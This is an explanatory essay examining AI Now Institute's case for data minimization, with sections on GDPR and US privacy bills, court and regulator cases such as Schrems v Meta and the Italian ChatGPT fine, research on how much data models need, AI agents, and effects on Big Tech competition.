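# AI Now's case for data minimization as a tool against AI harms and Big Tech

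## What AI Now proposed and what data minimization means

Data minimization is the rule that an organization may collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a legitimate, stated purpose. A pharmacy filling a prescription, for example, has no need for the customer's contact list. The rule predates the current AI boom and is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and of more than a hundred similar laws around the world. Lawyers have mostly thought of it as a way to protect privacy.

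In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group founded in 2017, made a broader case for data minimization. *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West 2023) argued that strict limits on personal data would make some harmful AI systems impossible to build and would also reduce the power of the largest technology firms. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West had recently left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces both consumer protection and competition law. The FTC had asked several people from AI Now in 2021 to advise its chair's office on AI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during Kak and Myers West's last month there. Working at an agency with both responsibilities may have led them to look for one tool that could serve both.

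Data minimization itself takes up only four pages of a report that runs past a hundred, but much of the rest leans on it.

### Three limits that do not depend on consent

The AI Now Institute uses "data minimization" as an umbrella term for limits on what data a firm may collect, what it may do with the data afterward (purpose), and how long it may keep the data (retention). A shopping app can fairly collect a delivery address, but it might break the purpose limit by training a pricing model on a million of those addresses, and the retention limit by keeping them ten years after the parcels arrived. Under each limit, the firm has to show that what it does is necessary and proportionate. Laws of this type usually set a stricter test for sensitive data such as fingerprints or face scans.

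The purpose limit matters most for AI. Privacy lawyers call any use of data beyond its original purpose a secondary use, and training a model on old customer records is a clear example. Kak and Myers West describe AI as a composite of data, models and large-scale computing power, so they see rules about data as rules about AI. For example, an employer barred from recording workers' faces and voices cannot run software that claims to read their moods.

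For years the main American alternative has been notice and consent, under which a firm may collect more or less what it likes as long as it tells people and they agree. The AI Now Institute calls this an "abject failure" and says that most experts now share the criticism. Kak later gave Congress some of the reasons, in testimony written with a co-author. *Safeguarding Data and Innovation*, presented at a House hearing in October 2023, argues that an employer who wants to install monitoring software has so much power over the staff that their agreement means little. *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, presented to a Senate committee the following July, discusses an AI health coach that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that same week. The product would combine records of sleep, meals and exercise with medical data. Its backers answered privacy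 worries by saying that users choose what to share. Kak replied that an ordinary person can hardly foresee a leak or a misuse years later. Firms can also change their terms, as Google and Meta had both recently done to allow AI training on user data.

Data minimization applies whatever the user clicks, and it moves the work of protecting personal data from the individual to the firm. Under California's privacy law, Walmart reported 55,351 requests to stop selling personal information, 16,375 to see it and 2,542 to delete it. Kak gave the House committee these figures as evidence that individual rights are useful, and Walmart did grant most of the requests. But California has about 39 million people, and very few of them use rights that each person must exercise alone, one company at a time.

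### Three ways to write the rule

How hard data minimization bites depends on the wording. Suppose the shopping app wants to log everywhere its users go and keep the log.

The GDPR has a broad necessity test in Article 5(1)(c), which says personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" in relation to "the purposes for which they are processed". The problem is that the firm picks the purpose. Delivering a parcel requires an address but no location history. If the firm instead wants to work out which offers each shopper will fall for, its lawyers can argue that a year of movements is relevant, and a regulator then has to decide whether less would do. *What does the recent CJEU decision in Schrems v Meta mean*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the processing must first meet all the Article 5 principles, then rest on one of the legal grounds in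 Article 6, such as consent, and then respect individual rights such as access and deletion.

The GDPR ties limits on data to the firm's purpose, while recent American bills tie them to the customer's request, an approach called the service-based standard. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 federal bill, would have limited firms to data "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for supplying a particular product or service that the customer had asked for, or for one of a list of permitted purposes. Its 2024 successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), used "necessary, proportionate, and limited" and also tied the limit to the requested product or service. Maryland's privacy statute uses nearly the same wording as the ADPPA for collection, but requires sensitive data to be "strictly necessary". Like the ADPPA, it counts precise location as sensitive.

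This changes the answer for the app. A shopper who asks for the nearest store has requested something that needs one current location reading, which doesn't justify keeping a year of them. But the result still depends on how the service is defined. If the company adds a feature called "deals along your daily route" and the shopper switches it on, the history becomes necessary to something the shopper requested. A regulator would then have to decide whether the feature is real or a pretext, which is the kind of judgment call the standard was supposed to reduce.

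A bright-line rule avoids the judgment call by banning a specific practice outright. The usual example is a ban on behavioral advertising, which targets individuals with ads based on records of what they do. Under such a ban, the app could not use location history to choose ads, even if doing so were useful and the shopper had gladly agreed. The weakness is that each rule covers only the practice it names, so the company could still use the same history to set each shopper's prices unless another ban prevented it.

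In 2023, AI Now argued that the broad test had disappointed and that bright lines showed "greater promise". It suggested banning the use of personal data for targeted advertising, or at least the use of sensitive data for any secondary purpose. It also suggested banning the collection of biometric data from children, or in workplaces, schools and hiring. AI Now counts all of these as data minimization, which stretches the term. A ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, involves no necessity test, and someone could support it without caring how much data firms hold in general. The success of such a ban would therefore not prove that a general limit on data would work too.

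### Was the broad test really too vague?

The AI Now Institute argued that the GDPR's data minimization rule lets companies decide for themselves what it requires, because the words "necessary" and "proportionate" leave too much room for interpretation and the agencies that enforce them have too much to do. The chapter lists questions that AI Now said remained open "despite almost a decade of enforcement": whether maximizing advertising revenue is a reasonable purpose, whether it would then justify practically unlimited collection, and how far a firm can stretch a security reason to keep data indefinitely. (The GDPR had applied for just under five years at that point.) AI Now found only scattered cases in which a regulator had turned the principle into a firm prohibition, such as a Swedish decision against using facial recognition to take attendance in schools.

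Eighteen months later, the EU's highest court considered the question of unlimited collection in almost the same terms as AI Now. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had sued Meta in 2014. He had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but he saw ads clearly aimed at gay men. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), a press summary, explains where such inferences can come from. Meta gathers data from other companies' sites and apps through small pieces of embedded code. Loading a page with a Facebook "like" button sends data to Meta even if the visitor doesn't click it.

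The Austrian Supreme Court asked whether Meta could pool all of this data for advertising without limits on time or type of data. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 5(1)(c) does not let platforms use everything they hold on a person for targeted ads in this way. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CJEU Rules That Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* quotes the court's reasoning that storing users' data for an unlimited period for ads is a "disproportionate interference" with their rights, and that using all of it regardless of sensitivity does not appear proportionate either.

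The principle's vague wording turned out to set a firm limit, which applies even when users consent. noyb's *CJEU* (2024), a statement from the campaign group that Schrems founded, points out that the principle holds whatever legal ground a company relies on, so a user who agrees to personalized ads has not agreed to let the company use all their data for those ads indefinitely. This makes the principle stronger than AI Now's account of the GDPR suggests.

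But the court did not specify a retention period or types of data. Its adviser, Athanasios Rantos, had said in an earlier opinion that national courts should judge the retention period and the amount of data case by case, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The final ruling also left those details to national courts. It did not treat advertising as an illegitimate purpose, either. A company that deletes old records and sorts the rest by sensitivity can still argue about how much data minimization is enough.

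The complaint about enforcement holds up better. The Austrian Supreme Court closed the case in December 2025. According to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), it had taken eleven years, three trips to that court, two to the EU court in Luxembourg and more than €200,000 in costs, over a claim for about €500. Schrems won on nearly every point of substance. The Austrian judges came close to the service-based standard when they found that personalized advertising "is not necessary" to provide a social network, as quoted in heise online's *Austria's highest court prohibits Meta Platforms' business model*. But European law still lets Meta ask for consent, unlike the stricter American drafts.

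Meta responded, according to bbc.bm, that the case concerned practices from more than a decade ago, that it has since spent over €8 billion on privacy, and that it no longer uses sensitive data to personalize ads. The Austrian court did say that it had assessed the situation as of 2020. A company that has changed its practices can fairly object to a verdict on its old ones, but the verdict covers old practices partly because it took eleven years.

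### Where data limits fit in the agenda

Kak and Myers West did not think data limits would be enough on their own. By "Big Tech" they mainly mean Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, and they trace these firms' hold on AI to three advantages. The data advantage comes from having wider and deeper records of people's behavior than rivals have. The computing advantage comes from owning the cloud data centers that nearly everyone else has to rent; AI startups are, in the report's words, "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The geopolitical advantage comes from Washington's tendency to treat these companies as national assets in a race with China, which makes any restraint on them seem like help to China. Data minimization acts directly on the data advantage but does little about the other two.

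The report also sets four strategic priorities. Companies should have to show that they are not doing harm, as banks and drugmakers do in their own fields, so that the public no longer has to find the harm and prove it. Advocates should stop treating privacy and competition as separate subjects, because firms exploit the gap. They should notice when industry has hollowed out a policy and drop it. And they should look beyond legislation to worker organizing and shareholder pressure. Data minimization is the plainest example of the first two: the firm carries the burden of proof, and a single rule serves privacy and competition together. (Whether it really serves competition depends a good deal on whether it reaches first-party data, which a firm collects from people using its own products, as well as third-party data bought or gathered elsewhere.)

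Kak and Myers West most wanted to demote the algorithmic audit, in which someone tests an AI system for bias or error. They argue that audits leave others to find the harm, and that a growing industry sells them with no agreed standard for passing. They also suspect that companies like audits because audits are mild. Microsoft supported Washington state's facial recognition bill, which called for audits and consultation, while many campaigners had wanted a ban on police use. Kak and Myers West would accept audits alongside firm prohibitions, but in practice they saw audits used instead.

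Someone has to check compliance with a data limit too. A regulator who wants to know whether the shopping app has deleted its location logs must inspect the company's systems, which is a kind of audit. But it is much easier to check whether a log still exists than whether a model is fair.

### From 2023 to 2026

AI Now has since repeated the proposal several times, with shifts of emphasis. In August 2023 it published a short platform, the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The framework combines the service-based standard with outright bans. Firms could collect or process sensitive data only where "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the person had requested. The framework would ban surveillance advertising and the collection of biometric data in education,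 workplaces, housing and hiring. It would also bar the dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI systems, which suggests that the three groups did not expect data rules to deal with those companies' computing advantage.

In October 2023, Kak told a House committee that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation" and asked it to pass the ADPPA as a strong baseline. Kak was also more specific about AI than the 2023 report had been, and wanted limits on reusing consumer data to train models. In July 2024, Kak told senators that a strong minimization rule would have discouraged companies from developing features like Microsoft's Recall, which takes continuous screenshots of whatever a person does on a computer. In both testimonies, Kak said an ideal privacy law would include impact assessments, which are similar to audits, but with independent assessors, testing before and after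 release, and real penalties, up to abandoning the system. This position on assessments was softer than the 2023 report's, or at least more practical, since Kak was asking Congress to pass a bill that already included them.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) returned to market concentration in *Artificial Power*, observing that after two years of supposed disruption the leading AI companies were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and two startups the giants had funded, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Now has since turned toward the physical side of the industry, and in April 2026 it released a policy toolkit against the spread of data centers. AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation*, a page on its data center policy site, urges states to adopt a list of outright bans. Several concern data and would prohibit using surveillance data to set prices or wages, or selling worker-monitoring data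 to outside vendors. The price-setting ban would cover the shopping app, but an advertising ban would not. The list names particular practices and does not include a general necessity test.

That may reflect what had happened to the general tests in Congress. A House committee approved the ADPPA by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. APRA began in April 2024 as a joint draft by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican. The House committee canceled its planned vote that June, two weeks before Kak argued for such a law in the Senate, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

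The debate in Washington then turned to whether states may regulate AI at all. Kak testified in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress dropped the ban that summer, but supporters tried again in the autumn through the annual defense bill. In December 2025 the White House ordered officials to draft a federal framework that would override state AI laws. The AI Now Institute urges Congress to reject any such attempt. In 2023 the institute was asking for a strong federal law, but it has since had to devote much of its effort to protecting states' right to pass their own.

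Maryland went further than any other state. Its statute took effect in October 2025 and has covered data processing since April 2026. Most other state privacy laws follow Virginia's, which limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes "disclosed to the consumer". That sounds like the GDPR but gives companies more room, because they can broaden the permitted purposes by listing more of them in their privacy policies. Like notice and consent, this approach relies on disclosure, but it requires less consent.

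AI Now's argument does not depend on any one of these texts. It does depend on three premises, and a person could accept one and reject the next:

1. Strict limits on collecting, reusing and keeping personal data stop harmful uses of AI.
2. The same limits weaken the largest technology firms, by reducing their data advantage.
3. What the limits cost in innovation and safety is acceptable.

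## Would limits on data stop harmful uses of AI?

An AI system's developers train it on data, and whoever runs it then feeds in new data about the people it assesses. If the law forbids collecting, reusing or keeping the data needed for either step, nobody can lawfully build or run the system. A regulator only has to prove that the firm had no right to the data, not that the software is biased or that it hurt a particular person.

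The AI Now Institute had two main targets for this approach in 2023. One was emotion recognition, software that claims to infer people's moods from their faces or voices. The other was biometric monitoring at work, which tracks staff by their fingerprints, faces or other bodily traits.

### What each limit would catch

Suppose a call center wants software that scores how cheerful its staff sound. If the center doesn't record calls, a limit on collection stops the project. But many call centers already record calls to settle disputes with customers, and they may be entitled to. A purpose limit would then be needed to bar the center from using those recordings to score mood. A retention limit would help less. If the center had to delete recordings after a month, it would have no archive for training its own model, but it could still use software trained elsewhere to score calls live.

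Fingerprint scanners for clocking in are a simpler target, since the employer collects the prints for that system alone. A bright-line ban on workplace biometrics would remove them all, and a broad necessity test would probably remove most, because a swipe card records working hours just as well. But under that test, the operators of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses might persuade a regulator that its doors need fingerprint locks.

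Emotion recognition may not need a ban. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, the written version of Kak's October 2023 House testimony, Kak and Myers West say researchers have repeatedly shown that the technology's foundations are faulty. If so, the GDPR's ordinary necessity test should rule it out, because data can't be necessary for a purpose it doesn't serve. The ban would matter more if the software improved and employers could honestly say it worked.

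Employers could get around both bans. They can rank warehouse workers by scanning speed and log-in times without biometric data, and they can use a language model to estimate someone's mood from chat messages. The EU's AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, so software that analyzes only text falls outside the ban.

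The general privacy bills have a larger gap in their coverage of workers. The ADPPA excluded most of the data that employers hold about their employees, and Maryland's law doesn't cover people acting in an employment context. Passing the ADPPA would have done little for the call center's staff. Workplace monitoring would need a separate rule, which AI Now also proposed.

### Five cases and the rules that decided them

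AI Now's evidence that data rules already restrain AI comes largely from five cases, one in the 2023 report and four in the House testimony. Kak and Myers West offered those four to show that privacy law in general can govern AI. The cases do show this, but they are weaker evidence for data minimization in particular.

The best case for minimization comes from a Swedish school, although AI Now's footnote cites the wrong decision. The footnote links to EDPB's *Swedish DPA* (2021), a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. That notice is about police officers who had used the face-search service Clearview AI. The school case dates from 2019. According to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå used facial recognition cameras to record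 the attendance of 22 students for three weeks. Taking attendance by hand took about ten minutes per class, and the school board claimed automation would save 17,280 hours of work a year. The students' guardians had agreed, and the school kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cabinet.

Sweden's privacy regulator found that a school using face scans to take attendance could have done so in less intrusive ways, so the scans were disproportionate to the purpose. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) reports a fine of 200,000 kronor, about €20,000. It adds that consent was invalid because of the "clear imbalance" between student and school, and that the school had not properly assessed the risks. AI Now wrote that the regulator had "outlawed" facial recognition in schools, which overstates a fine and a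 warning to one municipality. The invalid consent would also have been enough to stop the project without any finding on minimization. Still, the regulator found that a working AI system failed the necessity test.

The Alexa case is the next closest example. Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and used them to improve its voice assistant, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle the FTC's charges. Kak and Myers West present this as enforcement of purpose limitation, but the case relied largely on a retention rule in the US children's privacy law, which lets companies keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary. Amazon lost some training data but kept selling Alexa.

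Clearview AI claimed to have taken more than 10 billion faceprints from photos online. Under a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it may not offer its database to most private businesses in the United States. The law behind the settlement, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data. This was a near-ban for Clearview, which could hardly ask billions of strangers, but an employer with 200 staff can just hand out a form, which is why AI Now distrusts consent. The settlement also lets police outside Illinois use the service, and Illinois police can return to it after five years.

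In Amsterdam, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola challenged automated management, including firing, and won on appeal in April 2023. They relied on the GDPR's right to see one's own data and to receive meaningful information about how a company processes it. That right can conflict with data minimization, because a driver who wants to contest a dismissal needs the company to have kept the records behind it.

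### The rise and fall of the Italian case

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, ten days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Kak and Myers West cite this as proof that countries with privacy laws could act fast. But the service came back within about a month, after OpenAI explained its practices more fully and let users keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model or remove what it had already learned.

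The Garante kept investigating, and in late 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The other findings concerned an unreported data breach, poor disclosure, missing age checks and a public information campaign that OpenAI had failed to run properly. None was a breach of the minimization principle in Article 5(1)(c).

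A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* explains that the judge examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base takes the lead on that company. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and Ireland's regulator recognized it as the company's European base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The case therefore fell under the Irish regulator's jurisdiction, and nobody has ruled on whether the training was lawful.

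According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this had been the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. AI Now's example showed that a regulator can interrupt a service quickly, but three years later it had led to no lasting limit on the data OpenAI may use for training.

### When the purpose is to train a general-purpose model

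Taking attendance is a narrow purpose, so the Swedish regulator could ask whether the school needed face scans for it. That question is much harder to answer for a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which developers build for many tasks. If the purpose is "training a capable model", almost any text helps a little. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503310269*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that building such a model should itself count as a sufficient purpose, because users decide later what to do with it. Nobody can list a chatbot's uses in advance, but a regulator who accepted this argument would have little basis for calling any data unnecessary.

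Much of the text also comes from scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. People who posted on a forum in 2012 never asked an AI developer for a service, so a service-based standard would seem to rule out using their posts. The ADPPA avoided that result by exempting publicly available information. The GDPR has no such general exemption, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets out what minimization could require. Before scraping, a developer could consider using synthetic data, define exactly what to collect, and skip sites that are full of sensitive material or that clearly disallow scraping. Afterward, it could, for instance, filter out strings that look like phone numbers or replace real data with synthetic data.

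These sensible steps would keep some people's details out of a training set, but they would not prevent anyone from building the model. For general-purpose AI, the EDPB treats minimization as a way to clean up the data, whereas AI Now had hoped it would determine which systems get built.

European law may also become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to clarify that AI training can count as a "legitimate interest", a GDPR legal ground that does not require consent. Maximilian Schrems, who brought the Meta case, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. That may overstate the effect, since a company with a legal ground must still respect the minimization principle. But that principle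 fits model training loosely, so much of people's protection comes from requiring a legal ground.

Even a strict limit on sensitive data can miss sensitive facts, because models can infer them from other data. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time, though few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. Language models can also infer personal facts from ordinary writing. Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a complaint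 about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic maneuver, reveals that the writer lives in Melbourne.

A collection rule that lists sensitive categories would not cover harmless-looking data from which a company can infer sensitive information. Lawmakers can forbid the inference itself, but then a regulator has to monitor what the company does with that data.

### What the Irish regulator found

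Most of the large American technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) sees perhaps more AI products before launch than any other privacy regulator. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, reviews its supervision of about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal investigations. Companies show the DPC their plans, and the DPC tries to change the design before the companies process anyone's data.

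In its press release, the Data Protection Commission (2026) credits the process with "significant improvements" in several areas, including minimization. Most of the engagements ended in recommendations. But its main concerns were whether companies could rely on legitimate interests for training and whether they gave people enough information. Woollacott (2026) reports that 72% of the supervision decisions involved transparency problems.

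Meta and LinkedIn show what such an improvement looks like. Both wanted to train generative models on European users' data, and the DPC required them to add minimization measures, clearer notices and protections for minors, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a law firm's summary. Both companies then went ahead with the training in 2025. The regulator's record is evidence that minimization changes AI products, but there is much less sign of it stopping one. (A company that drops a bad idea before showing it to the regulator leaves no trace in the figures, so the record may understate the effect.)

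### How much data can a model do without?

The word "necessary" also raises the technical question of how much data a company could give up before its system got noticeably worse. Biega, Potash, Daumé and colleagues (2020) tested this on recommendation software in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, using MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings, and a set of Google reviews of places. The software could often work with much less data per person and lose little accuracy on average, but some users got clearly worse recommendations. A regulator would have to decide whether "necessary" means necessary for the average user or for each one.

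Image recognition models can also do without some of their training data. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, removed half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photos, with no loss of accuracy. With CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, removing a quarter lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. These photos, of subjects such as frogs and trucks, are not personal data, and neither study covers large language models. Still, both suggest some reason to doubt a company that claims to need every record.

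However, the researchers first had to train models on all the pictures to find out which ones they could drop. A company using the same method would have to collect all the data before learning which of it was unnecessary, so the method suits legal limits on retaining data better than limits on collecting it.

A smaller dataset also doesn't necessarily protect the people still in it. Models sometimes memorize unusual training examples, and an attacker can then work out that a given record was in the training data. Carlini, Jagielski, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the most exposed examples from an image dataset and retrained the model. Previously safe examples then became exposed. Ganesh, Tran, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, tested several ways of minimizing a dataset and found that the privacy people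 expect from these methods didn't match the privacy the methods provide.

This is a problem for partial minimization, but it doesn't affect Kak and Myers West's simpler point about security, that nobody can steal information a company never collected. A student whose face the school never scanned is safe from any attack on the model, while one whose record remains after a 50% cut may be no safer than before.

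### AI agents and the open-ended task

Data minimization is harder to apply to AI agents than to chatbots. An agent carries out tasks for its user, such as answering mail or booking travel, and it can do more with access to that person's inbox, files and calendar. Frischmann and Schneier (2026), in *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, argue that the law should let AI companies collect and use only what is "strictly necessary for a user-specified and authorized task". Agents work unsupervised, persist from one task to the next, and pass work to other software that the user may never see. An agent with wide access and a vague assignment can gather a more complete record of someone's life than any single app could.

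Frischmann and Schneier also see the rule as a safeguard on behavior. If the user has to name the task, the agent has less freedom to find other things to do. They accept that this adds friction and think that's good. They point out that law firms, hospitals and banks already insist on defined tasks and limited data when they use agents, while companies urge consumers to hand over everything. That is a fair reply to the claim that such limits are unworkable, though most households lack the lawyers and engineers a bank has to write them.

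It is hard to say in advance what data a task needs. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train to a cousin's wedding. The date might be in an email, in the calendar or in a photo of the invitation, so the agent has to search for it, which means going through mail that has nothing to do with the wedding. If "strictly necessary" data includes only the invitation, the agent can't do the job, but if it includes everything the agent has to search, it includes most of the inbox. A user could also authorize a task as broad as "keep my life organized", which would make nearly all their data necessary.

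Limits on purpose and retention handle this better than a limit on access. The agent could search widely for the wedding date, as long as the company then deletes what the agent read and never trains on it. Frischmann and Schneier would allow exceptions with "demonstrably informed consent", which they distinguish from a few mindless clicks. But a company that wants broader access has an incentive to make the exception routine.

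A purpose limit of this sort has already had some effect. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on December 4, says that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages reached through agents and similar tools. After the regulator objected, they committed not to, before any court case. The DPC called such training "not compliant with the GDPR" and threatened further action where necessary. It did not name the companies, and their promises are only days old.

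The DPC also raised the issue of people who write to someone without knowing that the person uses an agent, such as the cousin who sent the wedding invitation. The companies have promised not to train on the cousin's email, but the agent can still read it.

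## Would limits on data weaken the largest firms?

A limit on data can protect people and still help the biggest companies. If a law stops every shop from buying information about its customers, Amazon loses less than a new shop, because Amazon has collected its own data on many of those customers. In a 2023 chapter called "Toxic Competition", the AI Now Institute argued that data limits have to cover first-party data, such as Amazon's records of its own customers. Limits on third-party data alone would leave the largest firms stronger.

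### Buying rivals for their data

AI Now traces the largest firms' data advantage partly to takeovers. In 2007 Google agreed to pay $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, whose software placed ads on other companies' websites, after Google's own version had failed to catch on. Google stressed at the time that its privacy policies kept it from combining its own records with those from other sites. One witness urged the FTC to treat worse privacy as a drop in quality, which merger reviews already consider, but the agency declined and allowed the purchase. In 2016 Google dropped the policy and could then tie all its records of a user to one identity, which made its ads more precise and more valuable.

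Facebook used data to watch its competitors. In 2013 it bought Onavo, whose app routed people's phone traffic through a private connection, and studied that traffic to see how widely people used rival apps. According to AI Now, this data played a significant role in Facebook's decision to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion the next year.

A purpose limit might have stopped Google and Facebook from using data this way, whatever the antitrust agencies thought of the deals. Google would have needed a better reason to merge the records, and Facebook would have struggled to justify using data from a privacy app to choose takeover targets. This kind of limit also restricts big firms most, since a company with one product has much less data to combine.

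More competition would not necessarily have protected privacy. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* (Stucke, 2025) calls competition toxic when companies earn more by exploiting their users than by serving them. Britain's competition regulator estimated that publishers earned about 70% less when they could not sell personalized ads but their competitors could. A publisher that respects its readers' privacy therefore loses a lot of income. *Disciplining Mechanisms* (Ormerod, 2026) describes similar pressure on television makers. Vizio and Roku sold sets at or below cost and profited from tracking viewers. LG and Samsung, which had charged more and tracked less, then built their own tracking businesses.

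AI Now rejects a common remedy in competition law, which is to make the dominant firm share its data. Sharing would help rivals compete, but only by letting more companies exploit records of the same people. AI Now would rather reduce data collection so that no company profits from it.

### The end of Google's Privacy Sandbox

AI Now's main example was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan announced in 2019 to replace third-party cookies in the Chrome web browser with tools that would reveal less about each person. A third-party cookie is a small piece of text that lets a company recognize the same browser on many websites. Publishers complained that they would lose ad revenue while Google would be unharmed, because it had its own records from search and YouTube.

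Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the complaint in January 2021. The CMA (2025) later said it had been concerned that Google would restrict tracking for other companies "while retaining this functionality for Google". In February 2022 Google promised not to favor its own advertising business and to limit its own use of data once the cookies were gone. AI Now doubted that anyone could check whether Google kept these promises.

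Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, so the outcome was never known. In July 2024 it said it would keep the cookies and ask users whether they wanted them. In April 2025 it decided not to ask users either, as Google's Anthony Chavez announced in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (2025). On October 17, 2025, Google retired most of the replacement tools. Chavez cited "low levels of adoption" in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (2025). The CMA released Google from its promises the same day, although all fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation had objected.

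Google never removed third-party cookies from Chrome, so AI Now's prediction was never tested. The CMA had shared AI Now's worry that removing them would help Google, but nobody knows how much Google would have gained. The outcome fits AI Now's complaint about treating competition and privacy separately. The CMA's competition concern went away because advertisers could keep tracking people across the web.

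### What a ban does to the gap

A law's effect depends on which data it covers. Suppose firm A holds 100 first-party records on each user and firm B holds 10, and each buys another 50 from third parties.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 150 | 60 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Ban on third-party data | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| The same ban, plus half of all first-party data | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
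| Ban on behavioral advertising | none usable for such ads | none usable for such ads | no gap in that use |

Banning third-party data makes the ratio of A's data to B's four times as large, because B had bought most of its data. Halving first-party data leaves people less exposed but doesn't help B catch up. It could even set B back if ads stop improving after about 40 records, because A could then lose half its data with little effect on its ads, while B's ads would get worse.

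A fixed ceiling on data would reduce the largest firms' advantage more than a necessity test would. If no firm could hold more than 20 records per user, a firm with more would have to cut down to 20, while a firm with 10 could keep them all. Under the service-based standard, a company that runs email, maps and video may keep what each of them needs, so the firm with the most services keeps the most data. Lawmakers could narrow that gap by stopping firms from pooling data between services. The EU's Digital Markets Act already does this for the largest platforms, as Kak and Myers West noted in their House testimony, though users can still consent to the pooling.

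Only a ban on a particular use of data removes the gap, and the gap remains for other uses. After a ban on behavioral advertising, for example, firm A could still train an AI model on its 100 records.

### Do AI developers need platform data?

The example assumes that a firm with more records has more power. For AI, that is heavily disputed. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2025 paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Abbott and Marar point out that startups built leading models without a big platform's user data. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of Google's and Meta's models in September 2023, and by November 2024 sixteen labs had models that beat GPT-4. In January 2025 ChatGPT had 59.5% of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 13.5%. Developers can copy public web pages, license archives or buy datasets. Unlike with a social network, people don't choose a chatbot because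 their friends use it.

Abbott and Marar also quote a broader objection from two competition scholars, Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer. Companies use data to make their products better or cheaper. If that counts as a barrier to entry, then so does any improvement an established firm makes, and competition itself becomes a barrier. This is a good answer to the view that holding a lot of data is unfair in itself, but it is weaker against the Onavo case, where the complaint is about how Facebook got the data and used it.

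Kak and Myers West argued in 2023 that private data would matter more as developers used up the public web. Reddit, Stack Overflow and X had already begun to restrict free copying. Google could train on YouTube and potentially on Gmail and Drive. Good data can let a small model beat a larger one. Kak and Myers West also argued that Big Tech could control even a market full of startups through the computing power it rents to them.

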